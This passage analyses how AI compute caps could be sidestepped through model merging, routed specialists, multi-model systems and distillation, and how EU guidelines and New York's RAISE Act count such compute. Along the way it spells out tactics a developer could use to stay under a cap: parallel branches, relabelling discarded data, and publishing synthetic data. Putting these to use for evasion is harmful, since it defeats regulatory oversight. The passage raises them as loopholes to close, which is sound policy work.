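In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) started from a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of public text. They trained separate experts on mathematics, code and educational text, with 50 billion tokens each, and joined them to the original in a mixture-of-experts model. The merged model beat a mixture-of-experts model trained on all the datasets together with the same compute, though that compute let the joint model process only half as much data. With twice the compute and all the data, joint training scored 51.5, compared with 47.8 for the merged model. In a second test, the method beat the released version of OLMo-2, an open model trained further from the same checkpoint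 with an equal training budget. However, the merged model needs 2.5 times as much compute to answer a question, so part of its advantage comes from being larger.

Kumaresan (2026), in *KALAVAI*, trained three specialists from one early checkpoint, on code, science and fiction, for 2,000 steps each. The paper compared them with a single model trained on the mixture for 6,000 steps. Joined by a router, the specialists did better than the single model by less than half a percent, effectively a tie. Plain averaging did much worse. It lowered the base model's loss by 0.165, compared with 0.422 for the single run, or about 39 percent of the improvement for the same compute. The fiction specialist alone did better than the averaged model.

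Wang and colleagues' work helps to explain why averaging falls behind. They built 10,866 merged models from bases of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with up to nine experts in each, and found that the average loss follows

L = L∞ + A / (k + b)

Here k is the number of experts, b is a small constant, and L∞ and A depend on the size of the base model. Five experts gave 85 percent of the improvement that nine did, and six gave 90 percent. An average of many task vectors can't be longer than a typical one. Adding experts therefore makes the direction of the change more reliable without moving the model further in that direction, while a single run with more compute keeps moving it further. Wang and colleagues also found that larger models merge more easily, so tests on small models may understate what averaging could do for models trained near a cap.

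In some settings, merging works better than continuing one run. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes how a company built a 32-billion-parameter model by training one expert for each type of reward and merging them. Reinforcement learning on all the rewards together needed 1.7 times the budget of the other runs to match the merged model, because improving one skill tended to damage another. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) is more relevant to caps. It reports that when further mid-training of a single model had almost stopped helping, spending the extra compute on parallel branches and averaging their best checkpoints still brought gains. The method merges only compatible branches, which may be why it avoided the collapse that Morrison and colleagues saw.

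These experiments involved far less separate training than case 2. Shi and colleagues' OLMo-2 experiment began with a model of about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixtieth of a cap of 10^25, and the extra training added only about 4 percent to the tokens it had already been trained on. Kumaresan's specialists were trained on some eight million tokens each. In case 2, the branches account for two thirds of the compute, and nobody has published a test with so little shared training at that scale. A developer who averaged those four branches could easily end up with a model worse than any one of them, so joining them with a router would be safer.

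### General ability and specialised skills

Most of the measured gains are in the subjects on which the separate models trained. Morrison and colleagues joined their four specialists to the original model with a router, and the overall score rose from 31.3 to 49.1. By category, the changes were very uneven:

| Category | Original model | Merged model | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
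| Code | 11.8 | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 45.6 | 45.9 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Reasoning | 29.8 | 30.8 | 31.8 |
| Knowledge | 28.5 | 28.4 | 27.0 |
| Chat | 48.9 | 38.7 | 43.2 |

The merged model's knowledge and reasoning hardly changed because the new data covered other things, not because of the merging. Retraining one model on all the data did no better in those areas.

In Kumaresan's experiment, the merged model did exactly as well as the relevant specialist on code, science and fiction, because the router had learned to pick the right specialist almost every time. The single run had a lower loss on fiction than the fiction specialist (2.083 against 2.219), apparently because training on the other subjects helped. Specialists trained separately cannot learn from one another in this way. Li and colleagues found a similar limit in 2022. Pooling the predictions of separately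 trained models worked when each model had its own subject, but did not work well when the developers had split the data at random.

Merging also seems to bring some broader gains. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Shi and colleagues' merged model scored 59.9, against 57.7 for its best component. On a set of college admission and similar exams, it scored 45.8, against 40.7 for the best component. Joint training with double the compute did better on both, at 63.1 and 48.1. Merging is therefore better for collecting skills in one model than for making a model more intelligent overall. That limits its use for avoiding a cap, but not by much if the skills that worry regulators, such as hacking or biology, are specialised.

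### Counting the compute in case 2

Case 2, with its base of 6 × 10^24 FLOP and four branches of 3 × 10^24 each, can be added up in three ways:

| What counts | Calculation (in units of 10^24) | Total | Under a cap of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest run | 6 | 6 × 10^24 | Allowed |
| Each distinct run once | 6 + 4 × 3 | 1.8 × 10^25 | Forbidden |
| The base once per branch | 4 × (6 + 3) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Forbidden |

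Counting only the largest run understates the compute used, because the developer could add a fifth branch without changing the measured total. Counting the base once per branch overstates it by including operations that no chip performed. An inspector who multiplied the number of chips by their running time and speed would get 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

Double counting would also forbid ordinary work. Suppose a developer trains one model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and averages its last ten checkpoints. Each checkpoint took nearly 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the total would be almost 2 × 10^25, twice the cap, for a run that used a fifth of the cap. Or suppose a hobbyist uses a home computer to merge six fine-tuned versions of that model, each with 10^22 FLOP of extra training. The total is 2.06 × 10^24 if the base counts once, but about 1.2 × 10^25 if it counts six times, which would put the hobbyist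 over the cap and in breach of the law.

The right sum is therefore 1.8 × 10^25. In longer family trees of models, each run likewise counts once, however many paths lead from it to the final model. The best objection is that this total overstates the capability of the merged model, which is probably less capable than one trained in a single run of that size. Erben and colleagues accept the point and still recommend adding up the unique compute, with any shared base counted once. A discount for merging would have to depend on the method and be revised with every new one. It would also reward developers for training in parallel to avoid the cap.

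The European Commission's guidelines suggest the same answer but don't state it. Their rule on merged or reused weights requires the total to include "the training compute used to train the combined model weights". This most naturally means the compute actually spent, which counts the base once. The guidelines' general rule, that providers should account for all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, supports this reading. But the guidelines do not mention shared ancestors, and a strict official could instead add up the totals of the four branches, counting the base each time. In case 2 the developer's duties would be the same either way, since both sums exceed 10^25. If there were only two branches of 10^24 each on the same base, the choice of method would determine whether the total exceeded 10^25. The total would be 8 × 10^24 with the base counted once and 1.4 × 10^25 with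 it counted twice.

A developer might train twelve branches, merge the best four and discard the other eight, which used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than everything else combined. It is hard to tell from the text whether the discarded branches count toward the cap. Erben and colleagues would leave them out. The European Commission is stricter about synthetic data: if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count, because the selection required them. The same reasoning applies to branches, so a cap should count the discarded ones too.

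An outsider who averages four firms' versions of a public model does almost no training, and so might stay far below the one-third test for downstream modifiers. But if the rule on combined weights applies, it would count all the compute the four firms used toward the outsider's total. The guidelines do not explain how the two rules fit together.

Erben and colleagues would make an exception for mixture-of-experts models built from existing models, counting only the compute of the largest component, because they argue that such a model draws on abilities its components already have. They warn that developers could use this to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and suggest a stricter rule if that happens. Under their exception, a developer who joined the four branches of case 2 with a router would report 9 × 10^24 FLOP and stay under the cap, while one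 who averaged them would report 1.8 × 10^25 and exceed it. This is backwards, because joining models with a router has worked better than averaging in every comparison above. A cap should not include this exception, which is also absent from the Commission's guidelines.

Merging would also weaken MIRI's draft agreement. The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to each post-training run, so a developer could train many branches of that size at once and average their weights. Branches below 10^22 FLOP could come from separate unmonitored clusters. The draft would need a rule that adds up the compute behind merged weights as well as the compute of successive runs.

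### Models that answer together

A developer can also leave the models separate and combine only their answers. In a mixture-of-agents system, several models respond to a question, and other models read those responses before writing their own. Harned's article for the law firm Fenwick, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a 2024 experiment in which six openly available models working this way beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0. Each of the six was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and Harned thought it unclear how compute thresholds would treat the combination.

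The result is weaker evidence than it may seem. AlpacaEval uses an automatic judge to predict which chat answers people would prefer, which doesn't measure whether a model can solve hard problems. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training compute, so nobody can say how much training the combination replaced. The six models and GPT-4o are also long out of date.

More recent experiments have tested simpler ways of using models together. Shi and colleagues had a language model read each question and send it to the most suitable expert. This scored between 40.0 and 40.8, less than the mathematics expert alone (42.5). Pooling the experts' predictions scored 43.4, still well below the merged model's 47.8. Kumaresan's system did much better. The table above counts it as a single model, but it hardly differs from a group of separate ones, because all three specialists process every token in full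 and the router only decides how to weight their predictions, without mixing the specialists' weights. It matched a single run with three times the training that each specialist received, but it has to run three models for every answer. The test covered only small models and only subjects for which a specialist existed.

Per-model accounting does not cover such systems, because no model in them has had more training than before. If a product uses six models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, every model is below the cap and their totals are not added together. The EU rule on combined weights doesn't help when the models exchange only text. The Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold doesn't help either, because it depends on the capabilities or impact of that model. Erben and colleagues think this is acceptable because, in their view, a group of models typically has no abilities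 that its members lack, so a group of harmless models should be harmless too. That fits Kumaresan's results well but the AlpacaEval result less well. It is also a claim about today's methods of combining models, so a cap meant to last for decades should not depend on it.

The guidelines may cover more when one company trains all the models. Read literally, the European Commission's broad idea of a single model counts all four branches of one base as one model, merged or not, with a total of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The same reading would also combine the compute of ten unrelated products that a company had fine-tuned from one base, which the Commission probably did not intend. It would still leave out models from different companies, like the six that beat GPT-4o.

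A cap could instead apply to systems, and forbid any product whose models together took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Such a rule would cover a lot of ordinary software. A coding assistant that offers a choice between two companies' models, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, would break it. A chatbot that uses a second model to check its answers for dangerous content would break it too, so the rule would penalize a safety measure. Software makers would need to know the training compute of every model they use. Even a person who copied one chatbot's answer into another would be operating a system of two models. The violation would also occur when someone uses the models, which is too late to stop the training.

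A narrower rule would treat models as one if their developer had trained a component to connect them, such as a router, and would then count every distinct training run behind the combined system. It would cover Kumaresan's system and all the mixture-of-experts methods, even if the developer stored the experts in separate files. It would not cover the coding assistant, the chatbot with a separate safety check, or mixture-of-agents systems whose models communicate only in text and have not been trained to work together.

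## How distillation works and how much training compute it saves

Merging models requires access to their weights, but distillation requires only the teacher's outputs, so it works between models of different designs and sizes, even when the teacher belongs to another company. How much compute distillation saves depends on whether the teacher's own training is counted.

### Learning from another model's outputs

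A language model reads some text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In ordinary pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In distillation, the developer adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. Take the words "She poured milk into her" and an invented vocabulary of three words:

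| Next word | What the text has | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| tea | 0 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| shoe | 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The ordinary loss is −ln(0.40) ≈ 0.92, which depends only on the student's probability for "coffee". Reducing it pushes down "tea" and "shoe" alike, although tea is a perfectly good answer. The teacher's probabilities carry more information, since they would push "tea" up and "shoe" down. The usual measure of the gap between teacher and student is

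distillation loss = sum over all tokens of q × ln(q / p)

where q is the teacher's probability for a token and p is the student's. In the example this gives

0.60 × ln(0.60/0.40) + 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.40) ≈ 0.34

and it falls to zero when the two columns match. Developers often mix the two losses:

total loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × distillation loss

With α at 0.5, the total here is 0.63. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found that a mixture generally works better than distillation alone, and that α should be lower when the teacher is weaker.

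A developer can also train the student in the ordinary way on text the teacher wrote, without using the probabilities. If the teacher finishes the sentence a hundred times, about sixty of the endings will be "coffee" and thirty-five "tea", so the student gets much the same information, but more slowly. According to Lu and Liu, recent commercial models mostly use this method. The choice depends partly on access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, explains that developers who own the teacher, or have a permissive licence to an open one, can also train the student on the teacher's internal activations. Customers of a paid service usually get only text.

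### The three costs

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study from Apple and the University of Oxford, divide the compute behind a distilled model into three parts. With the approximation of two operations per parameter for each token, their formula becomes

C = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, with S for the student and T for the teacher. The first term is the compute used to train the student. The second is the compute used to run the teacher over the student's training text to get the teacher's probabilities, and the third is the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher generates new text instead, the second term depends on how many tokens it generates, including any the developer discards.

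If the teacher supplies probabilities for every token the student trains on, running the teacher takes more compute than training the student once the teacher has over three times as many parameters. In case 3, a student with 70 billion parameters could train on 19 trillion tokens with its 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to supply probabilities for all of those tokens, which alone exceeds the cap. The developer in case 3 uses far less compute on the teacher because it generates only about 3 percent as many tokens as the student trains on. Developers can also store a teacher's outputs and reuse them for several students.

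People who count this compute differ on what to include. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) adds up the first two terms and finds that running the teacher usually accounts for most of the total. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, argues for counting all three. It cites Microsoft's phi-4 as a relatively extreme case of the second term, in which generating synthetic data with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4.

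### Distillation and ordinary training at equal compute

Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1 percent:

L_S = L_T + g × (A / N_S^a + B / D_S^b)^c

L_T is the teacher's loss, and A, B, a, b and c are fitted constants. The bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, so a very capable student's loss ends up close to its teacher's. The factor g depends on how strong the teacher is relative to the student.

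They used the formula to compare distillation with ordinary training of a model of the same size. If the teacher already exists, or will have other uses that justify training it, distillation gives the better model up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training catches up. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training with the same total compute is always better.

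Busbridge and colleagues note that distillation improved Google's Gemma and Gemini models, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's own models, while Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that it made their own models worse. Both could be right under the law Busbridge and colleagues propose, in which the result depends on the teacher and on how long the student trains.

Distillation therefore wastes compute for a developer who starts with nothing, but it can still be worthwhile under a cap that counts only the student's own training. For students above about 10 billion parameters and total budgets of 10^25 FLOP or more, Busbridge and colleagues calculate that a developer who starts with nothing should divide the compute about equally among training the teacher, running it and training the student. With 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, each would get 8 × 10^24. The student would be somewhat worse than a model of the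 same size trained directly with all 2.4 × 10^25. But the direct run would break a cap of 10^25, while the teacher's run and the student's run would each stay under it. Unlike case 3, this plan needs no teacher above the cap. It does extrapolate far beyond the models in the study, none of which can have taken more than about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to train.

Lu and Liu trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, once without a teacher and then with each of 24 teachers, which came in four sizes and had trained on six amounts of text. The best teachers reduced the student's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 4.3 percent on text like its training data and by 8.9 percent on other text. The largest improvement in average test scores was also 4.3 percent.

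Those gains are measured at equal student training and leave out the compute used by the teacher. Lu and Liu also trained models of the student's size without a teacher on more text, so the gains can be converted into compute. To match the best distilled students, a model trained without a teacher needed roughly 70 to 85 billion tokens instead of 50 billion, so distillation saved between 30 and 40 percent of the student's own training compute.

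Two of the teachers each reduced perplexity on other text by 7.6 percent, about as much as 30 billion extra tokens would have done. By the short formula, their costs and savings in FLOP were:

| | Teacher with 8 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | Teacher with 1.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.8 × 10^21 | 3.1 × 10^21 |
| Running the teacher for the student | 8.0 × 10^20 | 1.7 × 10^20 |
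| Student training saved | 3.1 × 10^20 | 3.1 × 10^20 |

Distillation from the larger teacher used more compute than it saved, even without counting the compute used to train the teacher. Using the smaller teacher saved some compute, provided that it already existed. The developer would have to distil it into more than twenty such students to save as much compute as was used to train it.

These savings may be overestimates for a model near a cap. Lu and Liu searched for the best α for each teacher and each measure, which makes small gains look larger, although they report the same findings with a single α for all measures. Their student also trained on only about 30 tokens per parameter, while the 70-billion-parameter student in case 3 would train on about 270. Busbridge and colleagues found that long training favours the ordinary method.

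### The older and larger figures

Policy debates include claims of much higher savings. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that training a distilled model can take about a tenth of the compute needed to train an equally capable model from scratch. They base this on studies of distillation and two related methods, kickstarting and reincarnation. In kickstarting, a reinforcement-learning agent learns partly from trained agents but may eventually outperform them. Reincarnation is a general name for reusing trained agents to speed up the training of a new one.

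| Study | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Kickstarting (2018) | Matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps |
| DistilBERT (2019) | 40 percent smaller than its teacher, BERT |
| TinyBERT (2019) | 7.5 times smaller than BERT |
| Reincarnation (2022) | 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier agent, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it |
| MiniLLM (2023) | 60 percent less compute than undistilled models of equal performance |
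| Orca (2023) | A tenth of the compute of ChatGPT, one of its teachers |
| MiniMA (2023) | 50 times less compute than its teacher, LLaMA2-7B |

Most of these figures do not measure how much compute distillation saves in reaching the same capability, which is the saving that matters for a cap. A student ten times smaller than its teacher saves tenfold only if it is equally capable, and most distilled models are not. Epoch AI reports, for example, that DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's performance for 3 percent of BERT's training compute, but the 3 percent leaves out the training of BERT itself. The comparison also does not show how well a model of DistilBERT's size would have done without a teacher. The kickstarting and reincarnation figures do compare equal performance, but for reinforcement-learning agents rather than language models.

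MiniLLM makes the right comparison, and its figure corresponds to a factor of 2.5, a quarter of the tenfold figure Pistillo and Villalobos assume. This figure, too, leaves out the teacher's training. Lu and Liu's results correspond to a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. Neither Lu and Liu nor Busbridge and colleagues tested the tenfold figure on a model of today's size, but nothing in their results supports it for pre-training.

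In case 3, the student's own training took 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Lu and Liu's factors would make it as good as a model trained the ordinary way with 1.1 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and MiniLLM's would raise that to 2 × 10^25. A factor of ten would raise it to 8 × 10^25, which is hard to believe because the student learned from the text of a teacher trained with only 3 × 10^25. The more realistic factors still make the student better than a cap of 10^25 was meant to allow, but not by much.

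Savings could be much greater in post-training, where a developer uses the teacher to add particular skills to a model that already has general ability. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that competitors can copy capabilities this way for a fraction of the time and cost of developing them, but does not give a figure.

### What students fail to learn

Students usually still perform well below strong teachers. In Lu and Liu's experiments, the largest and longest-trained teacher averaged 46.6 percent on the tests. The student averaged 40.1 percent without a teacher and about 41.2 percent with this teacher, so distillation closed only about a sixth of the gap.

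A smaller or less trained teacher helped the student more. After training on the same 300 billion tokens, teachers with 1.7, 3.8 and 8 billion parameters raised the student's test scores by 4.3, 3.5 and 2.8 percent. The 8-billion-parameter teacher had produced a gain of 4.3 percent when it had seen only 30 billion tokens. Differences this small in an average of fifteen tests could partly be noise, but Busbridge and colleagues found the same effect, called the capacity gap, in prediction loss, which is much less noisy. As the teacher improves, its probabilities become harder for a small student to match, and eventually the student gets worse.

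The capacity gap gives a regulator little protection, because a developer can pick a weaker teacher or an earlier checkpoint. The developer could also distil a very large model into a medium-sized one, then distil that into a small one. Each step adds another model whose compute someone has to count.

Gains vary by task as well. Busbridge and colleagues concluded that only the teacher's loss matters, however the developer achieved it. Lu and Liu found that this held for text like the training data, but not for other text or for tests, where smaller teachers with a higher loss sometimes taught better. One weak teacher made the student 0.3 percent worse on familiar text but better on everything else.

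It is therefore hard to predict a student's skills from the subjects of its training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's research, distilling a frontier model could help a student towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training exchanges contained little on those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures for this, and it has a commercial interest in discouraging others from distilling its models. If the finding holds, distillation is harder to contain than merging, where most of the measured gains stayed within the subjects the separate models had trained on.

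### Students that pass their teachers

A student can do better than its teacher if it also learns from something else. The easiest way is to make the student larger or train it for longer, and to mix the teacher's probabilities with real text. The weakest teachers that helped in Lu and Liu's experiments had fewer parameters and less training than the student. Busbridge and colleagues also saw some students outperform their teachers when the loss included no real next tokens. Their formula, as written, always gives the student a higher loss than the teacher, so it does not describe those cases.

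Even a teacher with the same size and training as the student can help. Lu and Liu paired two models that differed only in their random seed, each with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. Compared with training without a teacher, the student's perplexity was 3.5 percent lower on text unlike its training data, and its test scores were 1.5 percent higher. The student slightly outperformed the teacher on both measures and matched it on text similar to the training data. Furlanello and colleagues had found the same in 2018 with image models, which they called born-again networks.

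A developer under a cap could distill several times in a row. It could train one model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, use it to teach a second model of the same size with another 9 × 10^24, and then use the second to teach a third. No model's own training would exceed 10^25 FLOP, and none would start from another's weights. But each round would have to add something new, such as different text or rewards for correct answers, or the students would soon stop improving. Lu and Liu tested only one round, and even that was a poor use of compute. Training the teacher, generating its outputs and training the student together took as much compute as an ordinary run on about 117 billion tokens, yet a model trained the ordinary way on just 100 billion did clearly better than the student on every measure. The method therefore makes sense only for a developer who is not allowed to do the longer run.

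In mutual distillation, several models train together and learn partly from one another's predictions. This helps when the models make different mistakes, for instance because each has seen different text. A developer can also train several models separately, pool their predictions and distil the pool into one student, which may outperform every teacher. The ten siblings of case 4 would suit this. Large developers already train teachers and students together. Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth, and that for one of them, Maverick, it used a form of joint training called codistillation.

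### Distillation across company lines

In all these experiments, the same people controlled the teacher and the student. In 2026, American companies repeatedly accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models through paid interfaces without permission. Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, published the most detailed figures. The first three rows of the table come from its February statement and the rest from its September report.

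| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

Anthropic said the February cases involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It had given a lower number for Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) puts that earlier count at 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. The two periods only partly overlap.

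OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had collected the outputs of American models for distillation, according to a disclosure quoted in Just Security, a law and policy journal. MeriTalk reported that in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

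None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba, also accused, had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times by late June. The newspaper's report, Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology and noted that the whole industry uses distillation. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence for American claims that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Anthropic says it traced each campaign to a particular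 company with high confidence, but most of the records are its own, and even proof of a campaign would not show how much it contributed to a finished model.

If the allegations are right, the student's developer needed very little compute for this part of the work. Anthropic does not say how long the exchanges were. At a guess of a thousand tokens each, the 151 million attributed to Alibaba would come to about 150 billion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on all of them once would take

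6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^11) = 9 × 10^22 FLOP

or less than 1 percent of a cap of 10^25. The operations that produced the text ran on hardware serving Anthropic's customers, and the training of Claude had taken place before that. Only the first of the three costs would appear in the records of the student's developer, who would have no reliable way of finding out the third.

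## Whether a distilled model must carry its teacher's compute

Training the student in case 3 took 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the compute used to generate the teacher's data brings the total to 8.5 × 10^24, and adding the teacher's training brings it to 3.85 × 10^25. Only the last total exceeds a cap of 10^25, so the student is legal unless the teacher's training counts. Aguirre's plan would count it, but the European Commission leaves it out. New York enacted a clause on distilled models in December 2025 and repealed it three months later.

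### The European count

The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including discarded samples, if the public cannot access the data. But a provider may leave out "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", where "parent" means teacher. The European total for case 3 is therefore 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which keeps the student below the threshold.

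Discarded data can matter more than that figure suggests. Suppose the developer uses the teacher to generate ten batches of 600 billion tokens and trains the student on the best one. Counting all ten adds 5 × 10^24 and takes the total to 1.3 × 10^25. But the guidelines also exempt experiments in generating synthetic data "that fail and whose results are discarded". They don't distinguish between rejecting samples and abandoning an experiment, so the developer could call the nine unused batches failed experiments and report 8.5 × 10^24.

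The total also depends on the method of distillation. Using a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B to supply token probabilities for the student's whole training text takes about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 5 × 10^23 for having the teacher write text. The guidelines do not mention the first method, but they generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and they exempt only the teacher's training. The student's total would therefore be 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the threshold. A developer who wanted to stay below the threshold would have the teacher write text instead.

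In codistillation, the student learns from a teacher that is still training, so the same forward passes can both train the teacher and produce the student's training data. Forward passes, which run text through the network, take a third of a training run's compute, or 10^25 FLOP for the teacher in case 3. If the student learned from all of them, the guidelines would both count that compute, as the work of producing training data, and exempt it, as the training of a parent. The student's total would be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP if the compute is counted and 8 × 10^24 FLOP if it is exempt.

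The compute used to generate text from another company's paid service counts too, since the public cannot access that text, but the amounts are small. Assuming the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba totaled 150 billion tokens, which is a guess, generating them with a teacher of 400 billion active parameters would have taken about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1 percent of the threshold.

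### From the April draft to the final text

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) does not support the claim, made in some accounts of the guidelines, that an earlier draft counted the teacher's training and the Commission then removed it. This draft, published for comment in April 2025, does not mention distillation, teachers or parent models. It counted the generation of synthetic data because this feeds directly into training. It also counted the training of any earlier model whose weights went into the new one, but a student that learns only from outputs takes no weights from its teacher. The draft left out activities before the large pre-training run, which would normally include training an older teacher.

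The final text of July 2025 therefore added an explicit exemption for the teacher's training compute, which earlier text did not cover. The Commission gave no reason, but the other exemptions suggest one. Providers may also leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. In both cases the Commission counts the compute used on the new model but not the compute used to make the tools for training it. This approach fits Recital 111 of the AI Act, which refers to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". A company that trained a teacher as a product in its own right did not intend to enhance a student it had not yet planned. This reasoning is much weaker if the company built the teacher only to train the student.

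The draft was stricter on synthetic data than the final guidelines. It had no exception for public data, whereas the final guidelines exempt all publicly accessible synthetic data. The draft also expected providers who obtained a dataset from someone else to make a reasonable estimate of the compute used to generate it and document their method.

### When one company makes both models

The exemption is in tension with the Commission's broad idea of a single model. The guidelines introduce that idea by naming distillation and merging as techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If the same company made both the teacher and the student in case 3, the two could count as one model with a combined training compute of 3.85 × 10^25 FLOP.

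The best argument against this reading is that the student has its own large pre-training run, which begins a new lifecycle. The April draft stated that a second large pre-training run by the same company produced a distinct model, but the final text omits that sentence. The final text also adds that the exemption for parents applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission evidently expected some teachers and students to be the same model.

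Taken literally, those words would let a provider leave out a model's entire pre-training if the model learns from its own outputs. That cannot be the intention, because the guidelines also require providers to count any compute that directly updated the model's weights. The phrase probably means only that a provider need not count the same training twice when the model also served as the teacher. By the same logic, if a developer cuts parts out of a teacher model and then distils the original into what remains, the developer has to count the teacher's training, because the student starts from the teacher's weights.

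A company whose teacher already has systemic risk might then owe the heavier duties for the student too, because the duty to assess and reduce risks lasts for the model's whole lifecycle. A rival that distilled the same teacher through a paid service would have a separate model at 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and owe none of those duties, unless the Commission designated its model. This puts the heavier duties on the wrong company, because the original developer already has the teacher's safety measures, while outsiders can copy a model's core capabilities without them, as the Frontier Model Forum warns in its brief on adversarial distillation.

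### Publishing the synthetic data

The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". This makes sense for model-written text scattered over the web, which a developer collects without knowing its source. The reason doesn't hold for a developer's own dataset, but the exemption applies regardless of who published the data, when, or why.

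The developer who generated ten batches could therefore upload them all and reduce the total from 1.3 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP without changing the student. The developer who used the teacher's probabilities could publish those and reduce the total from 2.3 × 10^25 to the same 8 × 10^24 FLOP, also without changing the student.

Publishing the data lets competitors use it for free and lets outsiders inspect it for copied or dangerous material. For a company trying to avoid some paperwork, these drawbacks probably outweigh the benefit. Under a ban, they might be well worth accepting, because the company would get a model that it could not otherwise have. Everyone else could then also train student models on the data without counting the compute behind it.

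A cap could close this gap by exempting public synthetic data only if the developer, its affiliates and its contractors had no part in producing it. Two companies could still publish data for each other, so the exemption should also exclude data produced by arrangement with the developer. Such an arrangement would be hard to prove, but the data would be public, and a dataset of several trillion tokens that suited one company's model unusually well would attract scrutiny.

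### New York's distillation clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has had three versions. The first, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or any model distilled from such a model. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, covered distilled models only if their compute cost was over $5 million. In March 2026 Hochul signed a replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which has no distillation clause.

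| Version | Distilled models covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of March 2025 | All students of a frontier model | Superseded before signature |
| Act signed in December 2025 | Students with a compute cost of over $5 million | Repealed |
| Act signed in March 2026 | None, unless the student's own training exceeds 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The December version was due to take effect about a week before Hochul signed the replacement, so it can have had little practical influence.

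The clause covered a student model if its teacher was a frontier model and the student met a $5 million cost floor, without adding the teacher's compute to the student's. Multiplying the figures in case 3 by ten to match New York's higher threshold gives 3 × 10^26 operations for the teacher and 8 × 10^25 for the student. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 10^26 operations at around $100 million. At that price, the student would cost about $80 million, so the act would have covered it. The $5 million floor corresponds to about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the main threshold.

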